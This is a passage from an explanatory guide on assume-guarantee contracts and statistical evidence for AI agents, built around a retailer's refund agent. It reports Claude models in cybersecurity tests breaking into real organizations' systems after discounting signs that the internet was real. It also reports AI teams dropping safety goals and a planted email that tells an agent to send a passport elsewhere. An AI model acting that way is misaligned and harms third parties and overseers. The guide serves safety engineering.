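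Researchers who verify multi-agent systems use the same approach. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2022) replaces everything around an agent with a simpler model that allows at least as much behaviour. Any strategy that works for the agent in this model also works in the real environment. In the paper's example, voters decide whether to show their votes to a coercer, who then decides whether to punish each voter. The model lists the coercer's possible actions but not the reasons for them. With five voters, the full system has 6.4 million states, and checking it was unfinished after two hours. The simplified version has about 55,000 states and took eight seconds to check.

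The disadvantage is that a strategy that would have worked in the real environment may fail in a freer one. A refund agent designed to withstand anything a claim could contain would probably refuse some honest customers.

### When two contracts rely on each other

A refund agent and a customer's agent might each have a contract of the form "if A then G", where A is the other agent's promise and G is its own. If the refund agent breaks its promise by demanding documents and the customer's agent breaks its promise by lying, neither violates its contract, because the assumption in each is false. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) explains when it is sound to conclude from such circular contracts that both promises hold.

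Two small programs each have a variable that starts at 0, and each program keeps copying the other's variable into its own. In the first pair of contracts, each program guarantees that its variable is always 0, provided the other's is. Both variables do stay at 0. In the second pair, each program guarantees that its variable will eventually be 1, provided the other's eventually is. The programs meet these contracts too, since each would copy a 1 if one appeared, but neither variable ever becomes 1.

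The two cases differ in whether a guarantee fails at a definite moment. A guarantee that a variable always stays 0 fails the instant the variable changes, so the first program to change its variable would break its guarantee before its assumption had failed. If the variables are instead supposed to become 1 and never do, there is no instant at which either guarantee fails, so neither program fails first. Properties that can only be violated at a definite instant are called safety properties, and circular reasoning is easiest to justify for them.

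It also requires a stricter kind of contract. Under the plain version, the refund agent could demand documents on Monday and be excused by a lie the customer's agent told on Friday. Abadi and Lamport therefore require the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption. For every step n:

if A has held up to step n − 1, then G holds up to step n.

When the two agents exchange messages, neither has failed before the first one, so both must keep their promises in it. If both have kept their promises through any given message, each agent's assumption has held so far, and each must keep its promise in the next message, so neither ever fails. Abadi and Plotkin prove a general version by this kind of induction in *A Logical View of Composition*. They also require the two promises to be about different processes. If both contracts made the same promise, each agent would promise it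 only on condition that it was already true, so neither would be committed to anything.

*Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) makes a similar distinction for systems that combine continuous movement with sudden jumps. The ordinary definition of meeting a contract is enough when components form a chain, but generally not when they form a loop.

A contract author can often replace a circular dependency with a sequence. Suppose the refund agent will pay if the phone eventually comes back, and the customer's agent will send the phone back if the money eventually arrives. Both can wait forever without breaking a contract. Now suppose the customer's agent must return the phone by day 7 whatever the retailer does, and the refund agent must pay by day 14 if the phone has arrived. The customer's agent then has to act first, and either agent breaks its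 contract if it misses its deadline.

All of this reasoning assumes that each agent meets its own contract. The retailer might be able to prove this about its own agent, but it cannot do so for a customer's. It might not even be able to tell which agent broke its contract first, because its log records every demand for documents but not which reports were false.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

Another approach is to make the agent unable to break the contract. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent must submit every action with a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and performs the action only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, and the untrusted agent has to find it.

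In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Three clauses must hold at every moment: spending commitments, including fees, stay within 2,000 euros; the passport goes only to the consulate; and every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The rating comes from a language model and a prompt that both sides fixed when they signed. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros. It pays the fee when the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa is granted. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

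The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent cannot prove that the booking satisfies the contract. It asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. It then books a hotel rated 8 for 900 euros instead. Later the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an address that is not on the approved list. The Airlock refuses this too, although it does not identify the email as an attack. It also refuses to release the fee while the visa is pending.

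The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent has to prove. Let C be the set of states that satisfy the clauses, and let D(i, s) be the set of states that could occur during an action with input i if it starts in state s. The statement is that for every state s in C that matches what the agent can see,

D(i, s) is not empty, and D(i, s) ⊆ C.

After the 900-euro booking, the agent can prove this for a second booking of at most 1,100 euros, because even the highest charge brings the total to only 2,000. It cannot prove it for a booking of 1,200 euros. The first half of the statement prevents vacuous satisfaction. If a tool's description did not cover some action, D(i, s) would be empty and every state in it would trivially satisfy the clauses.

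Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses then hold at every instant, whatever the agent requests. To conclude that the family is safe as well, they need seven assumptions:

| Assumption | In plain words | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | the checker accepts only correct proofs | the proof-checking program |
| Coverage | each tool's description includes everything that can happen while the tool runs | tool makers and outside services |
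| Control | the contract starts with its clauses satisfied, and the Airlock keeps them satisfied between the agent's actions | the Airlock's own control program |
| Execution | the Airlock runs as designed and performs exactly the action that the proof was about | the Airlock's software and the computer it runs on |
| Fidelity | the records describe the world correctly | recording programs and outside services |
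| Adequacy | if the records are correct and satisfy the clauses, the family has the protection it wanted | the two parties |
| Isolation | the agent can act only through the Airlock | whoever provides the Airlock |

The budget is the clearest example of fidelity. What the family pays must not exceed the limits in the payment instructions, those limits must not exceed the amounts in the Airlock's records, and the recorded total must not exceed 2,000 euros. The agent's proofs establish only the limit on the recorded total. The records cover the limits in the instructions if the payment program records each instruction before sending it, since the payment provider may charge the card before it replies. Whether the family pays more than those limits depends on the provider. If it adds a 30-euro currency fee to the 900-euro booking, the record still shows 900 euros and every later proof uses the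 wrong amount.

Fidelity also depends on what a record is supposed to mean. A booking record could mean that the hotel issued a confirmation, which remains true if the hotel later cancels, or that the hotel is still holding a room, which becomes false. If the contract uses the first meaning, the agency can use a correct record to collect its fee for a booking that the hotel has cancelled.

That would be a failure of adequacy, and the travel contract has others. Its goal requires a hotel booking for each of the three nights, but the hotels don't have to be in the same city. The contract also lets the agent pass over a better hotel for one that pays commission, provided the chosen hotel is rated at least 7. The Airlock enforces the clauses as written, so an agent with different interests will exploit any gaps in them. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest having other AI agents search for such outcomes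 before the parties sign, but someone still has to decide what the family wants.

Isolation makes the agent's identity irrelevant. The agent runs in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to the Airlock's files or passwords. It has no network connection except, if the contract allows it, to the company that runs its language model. Each tool receives only the input that the Airlock checked, and nothing else the agent does can affect the tool or the world. Anything that happens during an action could therefore have happened with any other agent making the same request, so evidence about the tools applies to all agents. If the agent had its own access to the family's mailbox, it could delete messages while a tool was reading them, and the tool's description would have to allow for that. When the contract allows the network connection, the company running the model receives whatever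 the agent reads, which can include the family's messages but not the passport's contents, because the contract hides those from the agent.

With these seven assumptions in place, the family depends on hotels, a payment provider, the provider of the Airlock and its own understanding of the contract. It no longer has to assume that the agent is honest, competent or resistant to manipulation, or that the agency still uses the same model as last week. For each condition that supports the guarantee, Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to record whether they have a proof, a named party who commits to maintaining it, measures that reduce the risk, or only a decision to accept it. The hotel might commit to keeping the room and the payment provider to respecting the limits. A party that accepts responsibility must also supply evidence, since a promise to pay for failures doesn't make them less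 likely.

The retailer could apply this idea to claims for broken goods by letting its own agent pay only after the warehouse has recorded the arrival of a broken item. G1 would then depend much less on what a customer's agent writes and more on the warehouse staff, whom the retailer can test. Honest customers would wait longer for their money. As with the monthly check on A4, customers could still break intact goods before returning them.

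Nobody has yet shown that the full system is practical. Ciliberto and colleagues leave open how much work it would take to write such contracts and whether agents could find the proofs in time. They cover only one agent under one contract, and leave the case of several agents sharing resources to a second paper.

### A simulation connected to the internet

Isolation can fail without anyone noticing, as it did in 2026 in tests of Anthropic's Claude models. Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how well it can break into computer systems, and some of these tests ran in an environment built by an outside company, Irregular. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it had access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026),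 models in these tests gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations.

Neither company knew about the connection, and the first two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had not detected anything. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. It searched about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, but missed a fourth from January. It found that one in August while collecting records for an outside review. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious. The assumption had therefore been false since at least January, and nobody noticed for about six months.

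The tests' safety depended on the assumption that the models could not reach anything real. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Both companies could have done this with ordinary tools. Telling the models they had no internet access was no substitute, because telling a component something about its environment does not make it true.

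A model that finds itself on the real internet may not stop. In July, Anthropic thought that the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. In September, it revised this explanation in a longer assessment. The models had discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of one incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model behaved much as before until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped by itself during the original test, but it usually continued when researchers reran the test from earlier points.

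These results do not give a failure rate for ordinary use, because the models were instructed to attack something and ran without the safeguards of the released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for an attack. But it also concedes that it drew overly strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what they wrote. Even with full access to its models, it misjudged why they acted that way. The retailer sees only the claims that customers' agents send, so it has far less reason to trust its judgment of the agents' intentions.

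### Teams of agents

Evidence about one agent may not apply to several copies of it working together. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below 1,000 dollars per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them at 4,000 dollars each. Even if it discharged everyone else at 500 dollars each, the average cost would be 1,445 dollars.

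Teams of agents sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The difference was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference, at 3 points. A team's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a team using the same model will do on another.

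Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the records of each run. Teams tested the finished sepsis program less often than single agents, found fewer harmful results, and were less likely to try to fix those they found. When the researchers controlled for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the gap fell to 4 points. The same behaviour occurred on the news task but explained less of the difference.

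Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to put one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change anyone's code. The study covered only Anthropic's models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

Contracts can reproduce this problem. Suppose the retailer divides the refund agent's work among four agents that read claims, examine photographs, compare customer histories and send payments. Each could meet its own contract while none of them compares the day's payments with the limit in G1. The retailer should make one of them responsible for G1 and give it the authority to stop payments. It should also test the four together, because A7's 20% came from tests on a single agent.

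### Rules, registries, suppliers and enforcement

The test incidents were also failures between institutions, because each company depended on an arrangement that the other had understood differently. Assumptions about institutions are easy to overlook because the institution usually still exists after the assumption has become false. The following cases are invented, but the retailer could face any of them.

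Suppose a new law extends the period for returning goods from 14 days to 30, but the policy service still supplies the limits that the finance department entered. The agent then refuses honest customers from day 15 onwards. A2 is true if "the limits in force" means the retailer's own limits, but false if it means the legal ones. The engineers should write down which they mean, and someone in the legal department should check on fixed dates that the retailer's limits match the legal ones.

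A registry can be out of date even if every entry was correct when made. Suppose a trade association lists AI agents that have passed an audit, and the retailer trusts reports from any agent on the list. An agent that passed in March may run on a different model by June. The assumption should require an audit of the version now in use. If the registry does not record versions, it cannot support that assumption.

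A supplier can do the same to the retailer's own agent by replacing the language model behind it without notice. Suppose the new model writes more polite replies but lets through 26% of false claims instead of 20%. On an ordinary day with 200 false claims, the agent pays 52 and breaks G1, although neither the customers nor the retailer's code has changed. The sepsis results show that two models from one supplier can differ a great deal. The retailer should ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes. In case the supplier fails to give notice, it should also test the agent every night on old claims it already knows to be true or false. The family in the travel example has a similar problem, because the Airlock makes it safe to replace the agent but not the model that rates the hotels.

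A clear rule may not be enforced. The retailer might believe A4 because the companies that run customers' agents prohibit fraud in their terms of use. That belief assumes that the prohibition exists and that someone enforces it. The retailer can test the second assumption by reporting 20 proven false claims and counting how many accounts are suspended within a month. If only two are suspended, the prohibition is poor evidence for A4.

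### What a legal contract adds

If the retailer cannot check A4, it can ask a company that runs such agents to accept legal responsibility if A4 turns out to be false. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that people have always cooperated without knowing one another's intentions, because someone who breaks a contract may have to pay compensation. The law generally does not treat an AI agent as a person who can owe anything, but the people or companies behind it may be liable. A legal contract can also give the retailer the right to be told of model changes and to inspect records, which improves its evidence about A4.

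Whether a penalty makes A4 more likely to be true depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose one company's agents file 2,000 claims a month, and the retailer asks for the goods back in 200 of them, chosen at random. A false claim has a 10% chance of inspection. If a false claim gains the customer 100 euros, the penalty has to exceed 1,000 euros to outweigh the gain. If inspectors recognize only half of the false claims they examine, the penalty has to exceed 2,000 euros. The company would owe the penalty while its customer keeps the gain, so the penalty works only if the company finds and stops the customers who lie.

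Compensation also requires someone to discover the breach and prove it. If a failure goes unnoticed, nobody makes a claim and the contract has no effect. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest remedies that start automatically when records disagree, such as a refund from reserved money when a payment provider's statement exceeds the agreed limits. This works for payments because there are two sets of records to compare, but when a customer falsely reports a phone as broken and never returns it, the retailer has only the customer's report.

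A legal contract also protects only the people it covers. The organizations whose systems the Claude models entered were not parties to the tests, and nobody had asked them to accept the risk. Even the retailer would be compensated only after the guarantee had failed. If a company promises to pay for every false report its agents make, the finance director can enter the company's name and the amount beside A4 in the register, but A4 should remain listed as accepted because the engineers still have no proof of it.

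## Estimating how often an assumption holds

Several assumptions in the retailer's register will sometimes be false. A1 limits false claims to 2% of a day's total, but nobody can rule out a day with 3%. The finance department wants to know how often the agent will pay more than 50 false claims, which depends partly on how often the assumptions fail. A probabilistic contract is an assume-guarantee contract whose promise comes with a probability. Definitions differ on what that probability applies to, so two contracts with the same 99.9% probability can give very different protection.

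### Three probabilities

Suppose investigators later establish what happened on 1,000 days. For each day, let A mean that every assumption behind G1 held, and let G mean that the agent paid at most 50 false claims. These figures, like all the retailer's figures, are illustrative.

| | G true | G false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true | 989 days | 1 day | 990 days |
| A false | 4 days | 6 days | 10 days |

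The retailer could report any of three probabilities:

- P(A implies G) is the share of days on which the agent met its contract. It is 99.9%, because only the day with a true assumption and a false guarantee counts against it.
- P(G given A) is how often the guarantee held on days when the assumptions did. It is 989 out of 990, which is also 99.9%.
- P(G) is how often the guarantee held on all days. It is 993 out of 1,000, or 99.3%.

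The finance department needs P(G), because it loses money whether or not the assumptions were true. If nobody can measure P(G) directly, the other figures still limit it. The guarantee fails either while A is true or while A is false, so

P(not G) = P(A and not G) + P(not A and not G).

The last term cannot be larger than P(not A), which gives

P(not G) ≤ P(A and not G) + P(not A).

For the table, the bound is 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011, or 11 days in 1,000. The true number is 7, because the agent stayed within its limit on four of the ten days when the assumption was false. The bound counts all ten as failures because the contract's guarantee doesn't apply on those days. A perfect agent would lower the bound only from 11 days to 10.

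P(A implies G) also counts days of vacuous satisfaction, so it can be high merely because the assumption seldom holds. Suppose the contract assumed only that at most 5,000 claims arrive in a day, and this was true on 10 of the 1,000 days. The agent paid too many false claims on 5 of those 10 days and on 400 of the other 990. It still met its contract on 995 days, or 99.5%, although P(G given A) is 50% and P(G) is 59.5%. In general,

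P(A implies G) = 1 − P(A) · P(not G given A),

which is never below P(not A). Even an agent that paid every claim would score at least 99% here. The bound on total failure reveals the problem, because 0.005 + 0.99 = 0.995 leaves almost nothing guaranteed. Anyone who reports P(A implies G) should therefore report P(A) beside it.

Specialists also confuse the probability that a guarantee holds, P(G), with the probability that it holds when the assumption does, P(G given A). *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate contracts for checking an AI agent's plan, surroundings and movements. It describes the probability of a contract in words as P(G given A), but its formula defines it as P(G).

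### Combining contracts that have probabilities

Some parts of an environment have no meaningful probability. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, let a contract mark each input as probabilistic or non-deterministic. The contract must hold for every permitted value of a non-deterministic input. The retailer could treat an approver's slips as probabilistic, because they happen by accident. It would do better to treat the timing of a fraud ring's claims as non-deterministic, because the ring will choose the worst day for the retailer if it can.

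In *Probabilistic Contracts* (2011), the same researchers and Legay extended the approach to reliability (whether a system keeps working) and availability (the share of time it works). They also proved theorems for combining such contracts. Hampus and Nyberg, who have since proposed a more general theory, include human behaviour among the sources of probability that contracts have to cover.

*Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2010) uses contracts with separate probabilities for the assumption A and the guarantee G: if A holds with probability at least p_A in the whole system, then G holds with probability at least p_G. In the paper's example, a controller should warn a device before sending it the shutdown signal, but omits the warning 20% of the time. The device always shuts down correctly if warned, and does so 90% of the time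 if not.

The assumption is that the warning comes before the shutdown signal, which happens with probability 0.8. A program then checks the device alone and finds that, under this assumption, it shuts down correctly with probability at least 0.98. The warning is missing with probability 0.2, and the device then fails with probability 0.1, which gives a failure probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The simple bound would have been 0.2, because it counts every missing warning as a failure. Knowing how the device behaves without a warning therefore makes the bound ten times smaller. The retailer could improve its bound in the same way if it knew that the agent exceeds its limit on only six in ten of the days when an assumption fails.

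Checking components separately also makes it possible to check larger systems. One model in the study, of three processes that have to agree on a value, had about two billion states. The ordinary method ran out of memory, while the compositional one took less than eight minutes. However, the compositional method can give a looser bound. For a protocol that assigns network addresses, it limited the probability of error to 9 in a million, but checking the full model gave a probability below 1 in a billion. Both methods need a model that contains every relevant probability, and engineers can write one for a protocol but not for the retailer's customers.

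Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that combines proofs with tests in simulation. It uses P(A implies G), and each result comes with a confidence level, which is how often the method would produce a correct lower limit if someone repeated it many times. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with probability at least

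p₁ + p₂ − 1.

Two contracts at 99% and 98% together give at least 97%. This bound does not require their failures to be independent, but the tool assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, so it multiplies their confidence levels.

Their main case study is an automatic emergency brake. The car estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle of the three readings. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy for vehicles above a certain width, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy when there is no rain or snow. If both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the middle one is too. Vin and colleagues proved this. Their proof covered 35% of the simulated situations, so they could devote all their testing to the other 65%. They also assumed, with 99.9% confidence, that the brakes slow the car as expected at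 least 99% of the time.

After eight hours of simulation, the tool gave a lower bound of 94.59% on the probability that the car keeps its distance, with 99.8% confidence. Testing the whole car without the proof gave a bound of 91.55%, which the combined method exceeded within 15 minutes. In a second case study, of a drone flying along a wall in wind, the proof covered 53% of situations. The bound was 99.81% with the proof and 99.61% without it, so the proof roughly halved the upper bound on the failure rate.

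These figures are for simulated machines, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference from real ones to future work. They also assumed the sensor makers' specifications were correct. The 35% depends on how often it rains in the simulation, so a manufacturer in a wetter country could not use 94.59% without checking how often it rains there.

### Probabilities for AI agents

In 2017, Jiwei Li, Pierluigi Nuzzo and co-authors developed stochastic contracts for software-controlled machines with probabilistic requirements. Bhardwaj (2026) observes in *Agent Behavioral Contracts* that contracts for such machines rely on well-understood sources of randomness, such as sensor noise. An AI agent's behaviour, by contrast, varies because its language model samples words at random and responds to all of the earlier conversation.

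Bhardwaj therefore divides an agent's obligations into hard rules, which it must never break, and soft rules, which it may break briefly. A contract has three numbers: a probability p, a tolerance δ and a recovery time k. Suppose the refund agent has ten soft rules about courtesy and clear explanations, with p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. The agent must then meet two requirements, each in at least 95% of sessions. It must break no hard rule, and whenever fewer than nine soft rules hold, at least nine must hold again within three steps.

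Both percentages apply only to sessions that start with the preconditions satisfied, so they are forms of P(G given A). Bensalem and colleagues describe the same notation differently, with δ as a level of uncertainty and k as the length of the period observed. A contract should therefore state such numbers in a full sentence as well as in symbols.

Bhardwaj tested the approach in 1,980 sessions with seven language models, and compliance with the hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%. A compliance rate of 88% is far too low for a hard rule that protects against something serious.

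### What a sample can support

Suppose the policy service answers 3,000 independent requests in a test and never returns a wrong limit. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the probability of 3,000 correct answers is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 0.001 and lower when p is larger, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. With no failures in n trials, the bound is roughly 3/n. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

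Vin and colleagues use the standard Clopper-Pearson method for other numbers of failures. In the retailer's second round of tests, the approvers stopped 27 of 30 invented claims, or 90%. The method gives a 95% lower limit of 76% for their long-run rate. The revised A3 assumes that the approvers refuse at least 70% of a month's unjustified large refunds, which seems to leave a margin.

However, A3 is about each month, and results vary from month to month. If 30 unjustified claims arrive each month and the long-run rate is 90%, the approvers will miss more than nine in about one month in 2,000. If the rate is only 76%, which the test did not rule out, this will happen in about one month in six, and the retailer would break its revised G2 about twice a year. The retailer needs more tests, a better approval process or a weaker guarantee.

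The number of trials also depends on the unit the assumption applies to. The agent receives 10,000 claims a day, but A1 is either true or false for a whole day. If it holds on all 91 days from April to June, the retailer has only 91 trials, and the upper limit on the violation rate is 3.2% of days, or about one day a month. To support the 1% in the bound on total failure, the retailer would need 299 consecutive days without a violation, and to support 0.1%, more than eight years.

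Establishing that A1 held on a single day also takes work. If investigators examine 300 random claims from that day, they can rule out a false share above 2% with 95% confidence only if they find at most one false claim. If 1% of the day's claims are false, they would expect to find three, so they would usually need a larger sample.

These calculations also require the trials to be independent. Suppose 3,000 false claims come from 30 fraudsters who each submitted 100. Claims by the same person resemble each other, so if one gets past the check, others probably will too. With a correlation of 0.1 between claims from the same person, the sample contains about as much information as

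3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 275

independent claims. If the check caught all of them, the upper limit for its miss rate would be about 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

Bensalem and colleagues warn that an AI agent's steps are not independent, because each one depends on what came before. They add that identical instructions can produce different plans, and conclude that standard sampling theory does not apply directly. The dependence between steps is a real problem, but variation between runs does not by itself rule out the theory, which also applies to dice rolls. The retailer should count complete runs instead of steps. Each run can count as one independent trial if the model and its instructions stay fixed, the runs share no memory, and testers draw the tasks at random.

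### Very low failure rates

Some guarantees need failure rates too low for any practical test to demonstrate. A common target for critical aircraft functions is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

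Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993. They also considered a remedy in which several teams write the same program and the versions outvote a faulty one. If the versions fail independently, the calculated failure rate is tiny, but Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates either. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They showed that someone who has seen a program run without failure for some time, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failure.

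Engineers may also have evidence from proofs, reviews and experience with similar programs. Suppose such evidence makes the retailer's engineers 90% sure that the policy service fails at most once in 10,000 requests, and they assign the remaining 10% to a failure rate of one in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, which combines earlier beliefs with new observations, 3,000 correct answers raise their confidence from 90% to at least 99.3%. Without the earlier evidence, they would have needed about 30,000 correct answers to reach 95% confidence.

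The improvement depends heavily on the failure rate they expected in the bad case. If the alternative to one failure in 10,000 is two in 10,000, the same test raises their confidence only to about 92%, because 3,000 requests hardly distinguish the two rates. Littlewood and Strigini had already pointed out that prior evidence for an extremely low rate must be extremely strong. A proof may provide evidence almost that strong for a small program, but no comparable evidence exists about a refund approver or a population of customers.

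### When assumptions fail together

Suppose a contract has five assumptions, each false on 10 of 1,000 days. If all five fail on the same 10 days, at least one is false on 1% of days. If no two ever fail on the same day, it is 5%. If they fail independently, the figure is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

The separate rates only narrow the range to between 1% and 5%, so a contract author with no other information should use 5%. Adding 0.1% for days when the agent fails even though all five assumptions hold gives an upper bound of 5.1% on total failure.

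Data on joint failures can narrow the range, but the calculation needs care. Bensalem and colleagues give a formula for three contracts that adds the rates at which each pair fails together. It can overstate safety. Suppose all three fail together in 1% of runs and never fail otherwise. Each is then 99% reliable, and each of the three pairs fails together 1% of the time. The formula gives

3 × 0.99 − 2 + 3 × 0.01 = 1,

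or perfect safety, although the true figure is 99%. Adding only two of the three pairs gives 99% here and never overstates safety. Their formula based on conditional probabilities is sound. It multiplies the first contract's probability by that of the second given that the first held, and so on.

If a contract needs every assumption to hold, it is better for the assumptions to fail on the same days, because that leaves more days without any failure. Shared failures are worse for a backup, which is only useful if it works when the main system fails. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two AI agents fail on the same task when one passes its work to the other. They ran 18,000 tasks and scored them with fixed rules, not a language model judge. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which at least one failed.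 Using a different model for one agent reduced the association between their failures, but choosing that model from a different company made no significant further difference.

Having a second copy of the agent check each claim would help the retailer much less if both copies tend to miss the same false claims. If each copy lets through 20% of false claims and they fail independently, 4% pass both, or 8 of 200. If 90% of the false claims that get past either copy get past both, about 19% pass both, or 38 of 200. The second copy would then prevent about two false payments a day instead of 32. The true overlap could be higher or lower, because this measure depends on how often the agents fail, and those in the experiment failed on about 39% of tasks, compared with the 20% assumed here. The study of permission prompts also found that a person and a classifier tended to miss the same commands.

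A statistical model of the dependence can hide the problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe three components that each succeed 60% of the time, with each pair succeeding together 46.5% of the time. A widely used model puts the probability that all three succeed at 39.2%. Another pattern of dependence fits exactly the same measurements but gives a probability of 33.0%. If the second pattern is the true one, more data on single components and pairs will only narrow the model's estimate around the wrong value.

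One way to estimate how often all the assumptions hold together is to calculate the lowest probability consistent with the measurements, allowing for sampling error. In a test with four components, measurements of single components and pairs gave a lower limit of 24.6%. Adding measurements of three components at a time raised it to 41.2%. If someone can observe the whole system, it is easier to count how often everything worked. The retailer should record which assumptions held each day, so that it can count the days on which all of them did.

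### When new cases differ from old ones

A sample of old cases is evidence about new ones only if the old and new cases are alike in the relevant respects. Statisticians call a set of cases exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. This is a weaker condition than being independent and identically distributed, but it still means that the newest case cannot differ systematically from the earlier ones.

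Conformal prediction turns this condition into a guarantee. Suppose the refund agent gives each claim a suspicion score and pays it if the score is low enough. To let through at most 20% of false claims, as A7 requires, the retailer takes 99 old false claims, sorts them by score, and pays new claims that score below the 20th lowest. If the next false claim is exchangeable with the old ones and no two scores are equal, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It gets through only if it takes one of the lowest 20 places, which has a probability of 20%. The guarantee does not require the scores to be accurate, although better scores mean that fewer honest customers have their claims refused.

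The 20% is an average, while A7 requires a daily maximum. Even if each false claim independently has exactly a 20% chance of getting through, the agent will pay more than 50 on about 3% of days with 200 false claims. The retailer could choose a stricter threshold, but it would refuse more honest customers.

If the new claims differ from the old ones, the calculation is no longer justified. Li and colleagues use the absence of such a shift as an example of an assumption that connects the design data to the real system, and note that once it fails, the confidence stated by a monitor based on conformal prediction can no longer be trusted. Suppose half of the new false claims come from a writing tool that produces convincing stories, and 60% of those get past the check. If the other half still get through 20% of the time, the overall rate is 40%, but the retailer will still report 20%, even after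 adding another 10,000 old claims to the sample.

The retailer can correct for some shifts. Suppose the check lets through 15% of false claims for clothes and 30% for electronics. When 80% of false claims are for clothes, the overall rate is 18%. When half are for electronics, it is 22.5%, and A7 is false although the check performs as well as before on both kinds of goods. If the retailer measures the two rates separately, it can recalculate the overall rate whenever the mix changes. It cannot do this for a kind of fraud that did not exist when it collected the data.

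We can bound the damage from a new kind of fraud if we know how common it is. Suppose at most 20% of false claims of known kinds get through. If at most 10% of false claims are of a new kind and all of those get through, then at most 0.9 × 20% + 10% = 28% of all false claims get through. An AI agent can also cause a shift toward new kinds of fraud, because people learn what it accepts.

### Reporting an estimate

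An estimate is useful to someone else only if they can tell which cases it covers. Bhardwaj and colleagues require a reliability certificate to state its lower limit, its assumptions and its scope, including the kind of tasks, the model versions and how the agents are connected. It makes no claim about anything outside that scope. For an assumption about people, the report should include the population, the period, the sample, the interval and an expiry date. Two of the retailer's entries might look like this:

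| | Approver's refusals (A3) | False claims that pass the check (A7) |
|---|---|---|
| Population | unjustified refunds above 200 euros, with earlier claims on the screen | false claims that people write themselves |
| Period | January to March | January to March |
| Sample | 30 invented claims at random times, 27 refused | 250 false claims found in random samples, 36 passed |
| Estimate and 95% limit | 90%, at least 76% | 14%, at most 19% |
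| Expires | 30 June, or when the approvers, screen or workload change | 30 June, or when the agent's model changes |

The population description should include what the sample left out. The A7 figure excludes claims from AI agents, so nobody should use it to defend A4. The period matters because January to March does not include the Christmas rush. The entry should also record whether the estimate is a long-run rate or the share of days or months on which the assumption held. Both figures in the table are long-run rates, so the retailer still has to calculate how often a single day or month will be worse than the long-run rate.

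The retailer should choose the sample size before it starts counting. If the engineers check the results every morning and stop on the first day they are good enough, they are more likely to stop after a lucky run, and the usual 95% limit no longer holds. Vin and colleagues fix the number of tests in advance for this reason. Bhardwaj and colleagues also provide a method that stays valid whenever the testers stop, which suits a company that wants to watch the results continuously.

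The estimate's expiry date should depend on how quickly the quantity has changed before. If the share of false claims that pass the check rose from 14% to 17% in one quarter, another quarter at that pace would bring it to the 20% in A7, so an estimate with a one-year expiry date would be out of date for most of that year. The estimate should also expire as soon as the model changes. Bensalem and colleagues point out that the contract can stay the same in that case, but its probabilities need new data. Once an estimate expires, the register should list the assumption as accepted instead of validated until somebody repeats the measurement.

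## When the system changes the environment it assumes

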